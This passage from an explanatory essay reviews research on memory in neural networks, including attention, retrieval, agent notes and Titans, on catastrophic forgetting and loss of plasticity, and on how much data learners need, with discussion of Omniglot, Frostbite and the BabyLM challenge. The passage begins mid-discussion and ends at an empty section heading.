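The sums cover token t and all earlier tokens, and d is the length of a key. These are the Neural Turing Machine's equations for finding and reading, with a different similarity measure and separate keys and values. Its equations for erasing and adding have no counterpart here. Each new token adds an entry to the store, and that entry never changes.

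Because the entries never change, a transformer can process a whole passage in parallel during training. A Neural Turing Machine has to process it in sequence, since each write may change what the next read returns. Transformers also learn connections between distant words more easily. Vaswani and colleagues pointed out that attention links any two positions in a fixed number of steps, while the number of steps in a recurrent layer grows with the distance between them.

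*Fast attention mechanisms* (2025) calls the growing number of comparisons between tokens the main bottleneck of the transformer design, since some models take in more than a million tokens. That is nearly 500 times GPT-3's limit, and standard attention needs about 240,000 times as many comparisons to process them. A transformer also cannot replace an outdated entry in its memory. If Mary moves from the kitchen to the garden in a story, both facts stay in memory, and the model has to work out which is current.

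The store also does not last, since each new conversation starts with an empty one. The older systems did not keep their contents in practice either, as Graves and colleagues reset the Neural Turing Machine's memory before each sequence.

Researchers were therefore right that recurrent networks needed something more than size. The best evidence is Kaplan's 2020 study of scaling laws, which compared transformers with LSTMs. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage about as well as the transformers did, but they stopped improving after roughly 100 tokens, while the transformers kept benefiting from earlier text. The forecast was wrong about the form of the solution, because language models did not need a memory in which they learned to erase and allocate slots. Whether attention counts as external memory depends partly on the definition. Its store lies outside the weights and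 grows without adding parameters, which fits the usual meaning, but the network cannot select what to put in it.

### Chain of thought as writing

A language model determines what it writes in a chain of thought and can read it back through attention. The text works like the tape of a Turing machine, except that the model can only add to the end. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much this adds to what a transformer can compute, depending on the number of tokens it writes before answering an input of length n.

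| Tokens written first | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only those that very shallow, highly parallel circuits can solve |
| About log n | Slightly more |
| In proportion to n | Also anything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do in one reading of the input |
| Up to a fixed power of n | All those an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a power of n |

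For example, someone might hide a ball under one of five cups and swap the cups many times. If a standard conjecture about circuits holds, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can immediately name the right cup for games of every length. If the transformer writes down the ball's position after each swap, it needs only the latest position and the next swap to work out the new position.

The proofs make some technical assumptions about the transformer and show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Still, they show that critics were right, in a precise sense, that a network needs somewhere to write. They also show that a transformer can do this writing without a new component.

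### Long contexts and retrieval

A million-token context is useful only if the model can find things in it. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a question and 20 passages, one of which contained the answer. The model was right about 76% of the time when that passage came first, but only 54% when it was in the middle, slightly worse than with no passages. BABILong, a 2024 test that hides bAbI facts in the text of long books, showed that popular language models effectively used only 10% to 20% of their context.

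Some tests are too easy because the question shares words with the answer. *NoLiMa* (2025) avoids this by asking, for instance, which character has been to Dresden when the text says only that someone lives next to the Semper Opera House. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, a quarter of the length it could accept. GPT-4o is now an old model, and these figures do not show how much the newest ones have improved.

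One likely cause is that attention divides a fixed total weight among all the tokens. Suppose the relevant token's score is 5 higher than every other token's, which makes its exponential about 148 times as large. It gets 148 / (148 + 99), or about 60%, of the weight among 100 tokens, but only about 0.15% among 100,000. To keep its share at 60%, its lead would have to grow from 5 to about 12. Models can learn larger gaps between scores and have many attention heads, so the decline is not inevitable, but a longer store makes the search harder.

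Retrieval avoids putting everything in the context. A search program finds a few relevant passages in a large collection, and the model reads only those. Lewis and colleagues published an influential version, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, in May 2020, the same month as GPT-3. Their system searched 21 million passages from Wikipedia by comparing lists of numbers, as a Neural Turing Machine does, and found the closest matches with a fast approximate search like the one Rae's team had used. It had well under a billion trained parameters and scored 44.5% on Natural Questions, compared with GPT-3's 29.9%.

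Lewis's team also swapped the collection for one from another year. The system correctly answered 70% of questions about who held political office in 2016 when it used Wikipedia from 2016, and 12% when it used the 2018 version. The swap had changed the system's knowledge without changing its weights. Its memory had millions of entries, as DeepMind had forecast for the differentiable neural computer, but people had filled that memory and the system could not write to it.

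### Notes and trained memories

Agents can use files as external memory that they write to themselves. A coding agent on a long task may keep a file of decisions and unfinished jobs, then read it after the agent's context fills up and is cleared. Unlike the context that attention reads, a file lasts between sessions, and the agent can correct it. This is close to what the differentiable neural computer was designed to do, but the agent reads and writes with ordinary commands, so no gradient passes through them. A model learns how to take useful notes through instructions, examples in its training text and rewards.

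Anthropic reported in September 2025 that a file-based memory, combined with automatic removal of old material from the context, improved an agent's performance by 39% on its internal test of search tasks. Removing old material alone improved it by 29%. Memory made a more striking difference on ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra's score jumped when OpenAI's software preserved the model's reasoning between moves. The model was the same in both setups, so much of its apparent weakness at learning new games came from how the standard setup handled memory.

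Some researchers have returned to memories that are trained along with the network. *Titans* (2025), by Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni at Google, combines attention over recent text with a small network, M, that serves as a long-term memory. For each new token, the system computes a key k and a value v, measures the error ‖M(k) − v‖², and adjusts M's weights by gradient descent to reduce it. These updates continue while the system is in use. A surprising token produces a large error and so a large change, and old contents gradually fade to make room. Titans handled texts of more than two million tokens and beat much larger models on the BABILong benchmark, though it had been fine-tuned for that benchmark.

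ATLAS, a successor to Titans from later in 2025, adjusts its memory to fit a stretch of recent tokens instead of only the latest one, and it stayed accurate on longer texts than Titans did. Both have a memory of fixed size, which keeps the computation per token from growing, but they must compress earlier text, as recurrent networks did. The published experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones. The largest developers disclose little about their designs, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them has adopted such a memory.

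## Forgetting and continual learning

Titans adjusts part of its network while people use it, which almost no deployed language model does. Developers train the model, freeze its weights and release it, and a conversation changes only what is in the context. In the 2010s many researchers thought general intelligence would need continual learning, the ability to keep learning from new experience without forgetting what was learned before. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, called the lack of methods for it a key barrier to artificial general intelligence.

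The barrier consists of three separate problems. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old skills when a network trains on new ones. Loss of plasticity is a gradual decline in a network's ability to learn anything new, whether or not it still remembers its old tasks. The third problem is the absence of learning after release, which developers choose partly to avoid the other two. Keeping a model's weights fixed prevents forgetting but also prevents the model from storing anything new in them.

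### Why networks forget

Suppose a network has a single weight, w, which it multiplies by the length of a taxi trip to estimate the fare. Town A charges 2 per kilometre and town B charges 4. For one-kilometre trips, the squared errors are (w − 2)² and (w − 4)². Training on town A brings w to 2. If training continues only on town B, the gradient is 2(w − 4), which doesn't depend on town A's fares, so w rises to 4 and the error in town A rises from 0 to 4. Training on an equal mix of trips from both towns would bring w to 3, with an error of 1 in each, because one weight cannot fit both prices.

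A bigger network could fit both towns. If it adds a second weight, v, in town B only, its price there is w + v, and w = 2 and v = 2 give the right price in both towns. But a network that learned town A first starts at w = 2 and v = 0, and it still forgets town A when it trains on town B. The gradients for w and v are equal, so both weights rise by 1, and the network ends up right in town B and wrong in town A. It had room for both tasks, but nothing in the training on town B kept w at 2.

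Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, in networks with one hidden layer, and Robert French was still writing about it in 1999. Researchers knew they could prevent it by mixing old data with new. Kirkpatrick's team at DeepMind accepted this but thought the method impractical for many tasks, because the stored data would grow with each one.

### Elastic weight consolidation

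Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed to protect the weights that mattered most for old tasks. They took the idea from evidence that a mouse's brain stabilises some of the connections it strengthens while learning a skill. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), appeared in a journal in 2017. While learning task B, the network minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_B is the error on task B, θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value after task A, and λ sets how much the old task counts. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how sharply the error on task A would rise if that weight moved. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back toward its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more to task A.

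In the taxi example, F is 2 for w, because the second derivative of (w − 2)² is 2. F is 0 for v, because v is not used in town A. With λ = 1, the network minimises (w + v − 4)² + (w − 2)². The table shows the results of different kinds of training on town B.

| Training on town B | w | v | Error in A | Error in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weight, no penalty | 4 | – | 4 | 0 |
| One weight, EWC | 3 | – | 1 | 1 |
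| Two weights, no penalty | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two weights, equal springs | 2.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Two weights, EWC | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Kirkpatrick's team saw the same pattern when they trained a network to recognize handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. Penalizing changes to all weights equally left the network too little freedom to learn the new task, while EWC let it learn the new task and retain the old ones.

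The harder test used Atari games. Each run had ten games, drawn from 19 that a separate network could learn to play at human level. The games came up in random order, and the network returned to each several times. Each game counted for 0 if the network played no better than chance and 1 if it reached human level, for a maximum total of 10. The total stayed below 1 without the penalty. Adding the penalty let the network learn several games, though it still scored less than ten separate networks would have. The network also used other additions, including a module that recognised the current game and a few weights reserved for each game.

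The team also found that EWC treats some harmful changes as safe. When they altered a trained network only in ways that should have been harmless according to the Fisher information, its score still fell. A review, *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021), called the method promising but considered its wider applicability and theoretical basis unresolved. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the work in a paper also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They confirmed on altered digits that EWC greatly reduces forgetting but slightly slows new learning.

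EWC did less well on photographs. *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022) cites earlier work in which a network learned five categories of picture and then five others. Its accuracy on the first five fell by almost 40% without protection, 20% with EWC, and 5% when it kept seeing some of the old pictures, a method Kirkpatrick's team had considered impractical.

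### Whether scale reduces forgetting

Ramasesh and colleagues then tested networks pretrained on about 14 million labelled images on the same two tasks, with no special protection against forgetting. A network with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% accuracy on the old categories, while one with 86.7 million lost less than 0.5%. When the larger network learned ten tasks in a row, it lost an average of 1.8% per task. Most of these tests used a separate output layer for each task, which reduces forgetting, but a test without separate layers showed the same trend.

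Larger networks trained from scratch did not forget less. Those networks differed in depth, though, and *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) found that making a network wider greatly reduces forgetting, so the kind of growth may matter. Ramasesh's team also found that larger pretrained networks represented different categories with less overlap. That may be why they forgot less, since learning one category would then disturb the others less, much as the taxi network could use v to learn town B without changing w.

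The same networks were much worse at keeping what they had learned in pretraining. The table gives their accuracy at sorting the pretraining images into about 26,000 categories, before and after fine-tuning on one other task.

| Network | Parameters | Before | After CIFAR-10 pictures | After house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 5.7 million | 27.2% | 18.6% | 0.9% |
| Medium transformer | 19.6 million | 37.0% | 32.2% | 7.8% |
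| Large transformer | 86.7 million | 47.7% | 43.0% | 30.2% |
| Largest convolutional network | 62.6 million | 44.6% | 20.8% | 0.3% |

Among the transformers, the larger models again forgot much less. But the largest still lost over a third of its accuracy after learning to read house numbers, and the convolutional network lost nearly all of its own.

The evidence on language models is mixed. Ramasesh's team fine-tuned models with 57 million to 8.6 billion parameters on film reviews and then on Wikipedia, and the best joint performance on both improved with model size. However, *CLaaS* (2026) cites research in which larger language models forgot more. Larger models may forget more because they start out more capable and so have more to lose.

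A language model holds a list of numbers for each token, which it uses to score that token as the possible next one. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) found that forgetting was concentrated in the lists for tokens that rarely occurred in the new text. A one-line change to the training procedure removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven settings, without harming new learning. Repairing the lists afterwards recovered less than 5%. The tests included models of up to 12 billion parameters, so much of the forgetting seems to come from a fault in ordinary training that more parameters do not fix.

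### Losing the ability to learn

Even a network that forgets nothing may lose its ability to learn new tasks. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, tested this with thousands of small tasks made from ImageNet. In each task, the network learned to tell two categories apart, such as cats and houses, from 1,200 pictures, then moved on to a new pair. The tasks did not get harder, so falling scores on new pairs meant the network was learning less well. Its accuracy reached up to 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th it was about as accurate as a network with no hidden layers, or less so.

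Other tests gave similar results. In one, a network learned 100 image categories, five at a time, and kept training on all the earlier ones so that it would not forget them. It ended up 5% less accurate than a network trained from scratch on all 100. In another, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk by reinforcement learning. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, although its surroundings had not changed. Abbas, Zhao and colleagues had found the same kind of decline in programs that cycled through Atari games (*Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

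Many units in the networks had gone dormant. If training pushes a unit's result below zero for every input, the unit always outputs zero. The gradients for its incoming weights are then also zero, so it stays dormant. Dohare and colleagues therefore reset the least-used units now and then, giving them new random incoming weights and starting their outgoing weights at zero so that they did not disturb the network's current outputs. In the 100-category test, resetting about one of the last layer's 512 units every 200 training steps completely removed the loss of plasticity.

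The paper's abstract concludes that gradient descent is not enough and that lasting learning needs a random component, which is a stronger claim than the results support. In the ImageNet test, a standard penalty on large weights, with no randomness added, kept the network improving over at least 5,000 tasks. But the same penalty did not prevent the decline in the 100-category test.

Larger networks lost less plasticity. On shuffled digits, the decline was worst with 100 units per layer, but it still occurred with 10,000. Dohare's team could not afford a systematic study of large language models, and they note that the problem may not arise when there are few tasks. A language model normally goes through only a few stages of training, so these results apply more to a machine that learns for years than to today's chatbots.

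### How developers work around it

Most developers avoid these problems instead of solving them. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) sorts the remedies for forgetting into replaying old data, penalising changes to important weights, and adding capacity for new tasks. Language model pretraining takes replay to its limit by mixing all the data in one long run, so there is no old task for a new one to overwrite.

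The usual way to add capacity is low-rank adaptation. It freezes a table of weights, W, and learns two much smaller tables, B and A, whose product is added to W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. The model can still get worse at old tasks while the correction BA is in place, but removing it restores the original model exactly. *CLaaS* cites evidence that the technique reduces forgetting.

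According to Dohare's team, developers with a large amount of new data most often discard the old network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together. For a large language model, that may cost millions of dollars each time.

Replay and retraining both require the old data. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) studied a case at Bosch where machines produce too much sensor data to keep. Models had to predict maintenance needs for 25 product configurations introduced over five years. Continual learning methods cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as plain fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration.

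### Learning from one's own answers

Some of the best recent progress on forgetting came from comparing supervised fine-tuning on worked answers with reinforcement learning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used each method to teach language models mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared those that did equally well on the new task. The models trained by reinforcement learning scored nearly as well as before on unrelated tests, while the fine-tuned models scored considerably worse.

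Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes the model less. They illustrated this with a small network that had to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. For an even digit, any even digit counted as a correct answer. The table gives invented probabilities for a picture of a 4, before training and after two kinds of training that both make the network 99% accurate.

| Answer | Before | After rewards for any even digit | After labels that always say 0 |
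|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.005 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.985 |
| Any odd digit | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The change can be measured with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), where p is an answer's probability before training and q its probability afterwards. The divergence is 0.43 for the rewards and 3.15 for the labels. Rewards strengthen correct answers that the network already gives, whereas labels may force it to give quite different ones. This divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71% in the language models. When Shenfeld's team chose the labels that would change the network least, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore comes from keeping the network close to the original model, which other methods can also do.

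Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) objected in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that such studies had used old or narrow tasks, some of which might have appeared in the models' pretraining data. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model in sequence on five newer tasks that combine pictures and text. The table shows its average accuracy across the five tasks, measured on each task just after the model learned it and on all five at the end of training.

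| Training | Just after each task | After all five |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO, the reinforcement method that DeepSeek used | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GSPO, a later variant | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| Luo and colleagues' method | 69.7% | 67.3% |

Reinforcement learning still caused less forgetting than supervised training, as Shenfeld's team had found, but a loss of 11 to 14 points is substantial. Luo's method derives from EWC. After each task it marks the weights that changed most and penalises later changes to them, which avoids the compute-intensive calculation of Fisher information. The model's average score on eleven tests of general ability even rose, from 59.5% before the five tasks to 64.3% after them.

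Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which many tasks lack. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by having a model teach itself. One copy is given a question and an expert's answer, while another is given only the question and writes its own answer. Training moves the second copy's token probabilities towards the first copy's. The model learned science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn, and kept each skill while learning the next. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) examines failures of related methods meant to improve reasoning, so the method may not suit every kind of training.

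Google has tried changing the network's design. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) presents Hope, a variant of Titans whose parts update at many different rates, so that some can follow recent text while slower ones hold older knowledge. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) reports that Hope outperformed EWC on tests that keep adding new categories. But the full paper, *Nested Learning* (2025), describes forgetting as a natural consequence of limited capacity, because a network must discard something to make room for new information. If so, the realistic goal is to control what a network forgets.

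### Whether weights must keep changing

People who believe in scaling favour Richard Sutton's essay on the power of computation, but Sutton is also a prominent critic of models that stop learning. He co-wrote the plasticity study, which concludes that standard deep learning "does not work" where learning must continue. Behrouz and Mirrokni compare current language models to a person with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new lasting memories. On this view, learning on the job is a basic part of intelligence, and a model that needs everything explained again in each session lacks that ability, however much its training covered. Fixed weights also go out of date, which was part of Marcus's complaint that deep learning assumes a stable world.

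Others think the weights can stay fixed. *DYNA* (2026) keeps new facts in a store outside the model, where learning them cannot overwrite anything. Long contexts and notes likewise keep an agent's recent work outside the weights. The best evidence for this side is GPT-6 Astra's success at the ARC-AGI-3 games with fixed weights. Developers also replace their models often. OpenAI had new ones in July, September and November 2026, so a gap in a model's knowledge need not last long. A fixed model is also easier to test for safety, because one that changed with every conversation might stop behaving as it did in the tests.

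Much depends on whether months of experience can be put into text. An agent that recorded 10,000 tokens an hour would fill a million-token context in 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, and would then have to summarise its records or search them. Those methods should be enough for facts, such as a client's deadline. They may not be enough for skills that people acquire through practice and often cannot explain, such as sensing which of a company's sales figures look wrong. Retraining could teach such skills, but only if the developer had the company's records and was allowed to use them in a model that the company's competitors also use.

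The games last only a few hours, and the experiments by Shenfeld's and Luo's teams covered only three and five tasks, so they do not settle this question. In a better test, two copies of a model would do the same job for several months. Both would keep notes, but only one would have its weights updated.

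## How much data a learner needs

Children learn to talk, and to play new games, from far less experience than neural networks have needed. In the 2010s several cognitive scientists concluded that networks lacked something children have, and that more data hid this lack without fixing it. Lake, Ullman and colleagues made the argument most fully in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016). They thought people learn fast because they build models of causes, combine familiar parts, and understand from infancy that objects are solid and other people have goals. Networks mostly learned patterns, so they needed a great deal of practice for each new task.

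"Data hunger" can mean the amount of data needed to train a network from random weights, or the number of examples a trained network needs to learn something new. In 2015 researchers had little reason to separate the two, because they usually trained a new network for each task.

### Handwritten characters

In 2015 Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum released Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. In its best-known test, a person or program sees one image of an unfamiliar character and has to find the same character among 20 from one alphabet, written by a different person. The team's program, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), represents a character as a short program for drawing it stroke by stroke. The table gives error rates from the team's 2019 review, *The Omniglot challenge*. The programs had first been trained on characters from either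 30 other alphabets or only five.

| Learner | After 30 alphabets | After 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% | about 4% |
| Simple convolutional network (2015) | 13.5% | 23.2% |
| Prototypical network (2017) | 13.7% | 30.1% |

People got 4.5% wrong, though they answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate.

Networks caught up on this test when they had more examples to practise on. One had an error of 1.5% after its developers rotated the practice characters to make four times as many and then distorted the images. *Local Contrast Learning* (2018) reported an error of 1.1% with the original 964 practice characters. But *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) still credited BPL with the record among systems that did not use altered copies of the images, so the 1.1% may have depended on such copies.

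The results with five alphabets are better evidence for the critics. The prototypical network had been trained to learn from single examples, and its error more than doubled when it was trained on fewer alphabets, while BPL's hardly changed. But BPL did well partly because its developers had built in knowledge of how pens make strokes. People also rely on more than five alphabets, since they have years of experience with seeing and drawing before they take the test.

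Omniglot has four tasks besides recognition, including drawing new examples of a character and inventing characters that would suit an alphabet. Judges asked to tell BPL's new examples from people's were right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. By 2019 no new system had attempted all five tasks, so success at recognition did not meet the challenge Lake's team had set.

### Frostbite

In the Atari game Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes, then has to get inside before time runs out. Lake and Ullman's team compared DeepMind's Atari network with a professional games tester. The network trained on 200 million frames, or about 924 hours of play, but scored less than a tenth as much as the tester, who had practised for about two hours.

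Improved networks reached 83% and 96% of the tester's score by 2016, but they also learned slowly. The network that reached 83% was at under 3.5% after two hours, barely better than random play. It was at 19% after 116 hours and 46% after 231 hours. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched the tester's average after at most 20 minutes of practice.

A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because people come to a new game after years of solving similar problems, while the network starts with no experience. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point, since people "never start completely from scratch". Given that concession, the 924 hours show how much prior experience helps, but not whether a network could acquire it through ordinary training.

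Later programs needed much less play. EfficientZero, from 2021, learned a model of each game and used it to plan. After about two hours of play per game, its median score on a standard set of 26 Atari games was above the human baseline. It used about a 500th as many frames as DeepMind's network, which shows that much of the data the earlier network needed was due to its training method. Two hours is still six times the 20 minutes allowed in the survey task that Grace and colleagues set in 2016, and EfficientZero remained poor at Frostbite.

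Agents trained on one game also remain inflexible. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested them on altered games. In Freeway, the player crosses a busy road. Two agents scored about 33 in the normal game but 0 when all the cars stood still, which should have made crossing easier. In the normal version of another game, Frostbite, three agents scored around 300 points, while a human tester scored 4,335.

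Prior experience made the bigger difference. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games after training on a vast amount of other material. Lake's team had said that machines should face new tasks as people do, with rich prior knowledge. Astra had such knowledge, but it came from large-scale training rather than from a grasp of physics and psychology that engineers had built in.

### The schmister

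Marcus wrote in 2018 that deep learning lacked a mechanism for learning abstractions from a single definition. His example was "schmister", defined as a sister aged between 10 and 21. He also cited his own finding that seven-month-old babies pick up a simple abstract pattern after listening to examples for two minutes.

The claim about definitions failed within about two years. GPT-3 could use a made-up word in a sentence after being given a single definition, and current chatbots easily answer schmister questions, even about relations a user has just invented. They do this through in-context learning, which nobody designed as a separate component. The comparison with babies is harder to make, because babies learn the pattern before they know any language, whereas GPT-3 had already been trained on hundreds of billions of tokens.

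### Counting words

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, including speech not addressed to them. That comes to 24 to 84 million words by age 12, which researchers usually round up to 100 million. The table compares this with the amount of text used to train several language models, counting a token as three-quarters of a word.

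| Learner | Words | Multiple of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Child up to age 12 | 24–84 million | below 1 |
| BERT | over 3 billion | over 30 |
| GPT-3 | about 225 billion | about 2,250 |
| Llama 2 | about 1.5 trillion | about 15,000 |
| Typical large model today | 15–22 trillion | 150,000–225,000 |

The last row uses LeCun's figure of 20 to 30 trillion tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need over 300,000 years to read that much.

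These ratios overstate how inefficient the models are, because models learn much more from their text than a child learns from speech. A 12-year-old speaks one or two languages and knows little law or organic chemistry. A fairer comparison would measure how much text a model needs to learn what the child knows.

### LeCun's bytes

LeCun draws a different lesson from children. In an interview that the Chinese technology site IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reported on 30 November, he compared the text with what a child sees. A token takes about three bytes to store, so 20 to 30 trillion tokens are 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounds to 100 and describes as nearly all the public text on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second:

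16,000 × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

A small child has therefore received about as many bytes through the eyes as the largest models get from text. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

If he is right to count these bytes, the older argument is much weaker, because a child who has taken in 100 terabytes has not learned from little data. Networks would then lack a certain kind of data, and the remedy would be to train them on video rather than to find a way of learning that needs less data.

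But not every byte a learner receives is new information. A child may spend an hour in a room where little changes, so most of what the child sees could be predicted from the moment before. Text is repetitive too, and a language model's loss gives an estimate of how much. In the scaling law of 2020, a model with 100 billion parameters had a loss of 1.67 nats per token, which means that it could not predict about 2.4 bits of each token. A token of three bytes is 24 bits, so the text could be compressed to about a tenth of its size, or 6 to 9 terabytes. If a good predictor could compress the visual stream more than about twentyfold, the text would contain more new information than four years of seeing.

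Nobody knows the true figure for vision. The retina compresses the image before sending it to the brain, so the optic nerve carries less repetition than raw video. Repetition is also useful up to a point, because a learner can predict new data only if they are related to data it has already seen.

A stronger objection is that blind children receive almost none of the 115 terabytes, yet *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) cites evidence that they learn language largely without difficulty. They also grow up to be as intelligent as anyone else, so human-level intelligence cannot depend on that quantity of visual data. LeCun could answer that blind children learn about space and objects through touch, hearing and movement. That is reasonable, but those senses supply far fewer bytes than sight, so the answer abandons the argument from the quantity of data. It leaves only the claim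 that a learner must act in the world, which needs other evidence.

Learners that take in equal numbers of bytes also develop very different abilities, so byte counts do not predict which abilities a learner will have. A four-year-old can put on a coat and notice that a friend is upset, but cannot write a program or prove a theorem.

### The BabyLM challenge

Comparing children with networks is fairer when both get the same number of words. The BabyLM challenge has done this every year since 2023 by limiting entrants' language models to 100 million words of training text, or 10 million in a smaller track. Much of the standard training text is transcribed or scripted speech, including film subtitles and conversations with children.

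The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The table shows the leading results for models trained on up to 100 million words.

| Round | Main change in the rules | Leading system | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | First round, with no limit on repeated passes over the text | ELC-BERT | 85% on BLiMP; Llama 2 scored 84% |
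| 2024 | Entrants could choose their own text | GPT-BERT | 86% on BLiMP, 2.5 points below people |
| 2025 | About ten passes at most | Simple Diffusion | 58.4 on a group of language tests; GPT-BERT scored up to 63.0 |
| 2026 | New track for English, Dutch and Chinese together | – | 80.75% on English BLiMP in the 100-million-word track, the best posted by September |

ELC-BERT lets each layer of a transformer draw on the outputs of all the earlier layers. GPT-BERT learns both to fill in hidden words and to predict the next one. Simple Diffusion, a diffusion model, learns by restoring hidden words. The most popular idea was to imitate childhood by training on simple text before complex text, but this brought no consistent gain.

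Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that no entry in the 100-million-word track beat GPT-BERT, which the organisers had retrained as a baseline under a new limit on passes over the text. Progress therefore seems to have slowed once entrants could no longer make hundreds of passes. Learning from a larger "teacher" model, also new that year, did no better than ordinary training on text.

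*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) gives the 2026 rules. The September score comes from *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), which also reports 86% for a model trained only on French, but on a separate test of Quebec French. The English scores of 2023 and 2024 were higher, but entrants in those rounds could train on the text as many times as they liked.

The first round shows that a network can learn most of the grammar in BLiMP from about as many words as a child encounters. Llama 2 trained on about 15,000 times as much text as ELC-BERT and did no better on BLiMP. This is strong evidence against the idea that networks need trillions of words to learn grammar. But Llama 2 did better on GLUE, a group of language-understanding tests, scoring 84% from examples in its prompt, while ELC-BERT scored 78% after fine-tuning on each task. The best entries in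 the 2024 round also scored close to chance on a test of everyday knowledge.

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviewed models trained on 100 million words or fewer and found that none consistently reached human level on grammar. One weakness is forming questions. To turn "The boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. Networks trained on 9.6 million words of conversations with children tended to follow word order instead of sentence structure. In another study, models trained on 10 million words and models trained on 50 million both did hardly better than chance on questions. By some estimates, children have adult-like grammar by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words.

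Bazin and colleagues also point out that ten passes over 100 million words make a billion words of exposure, whereas a child hears each sentence once. Using text similar to what children hear made little difference. Models trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on that much Wikipedia. Bazin's team infers that networks and children learn language differently, but does not claim that networks could never learn it from so little text. The tests leave out much of what children have besides words, such as gestures, shared attention and a reason to talk.

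### Through one child's camera

Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues combined images with words in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, published in *Science* in 2024. They used 61 hours of video, about 1% of an Australian boy's waking hours, from a camera he wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video provided about 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, mostly from his parents.

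One network turned each frame into a list of numbers and another did the same for each utterance. Training made the two lists similar when the frame and the utterance occurred together, and different when they did not. If the boy's mother often said "ball" while a ball was in view, the list for "ball" became more like the lists for pictures of balls. Vong's team then gave the model a word and four pictures. It chose the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, got about 67%.

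A general-purpose network can learn what some words refer to from a small part of one child's experience, without built-in rules about language or objects. This counts against the view that word learning needs special innate mechanisms. However, the test covered only 22 categories of things the child often saw, and the model was given transcripts, so it did not have to pick words out of speech.

### More computation instead of more text

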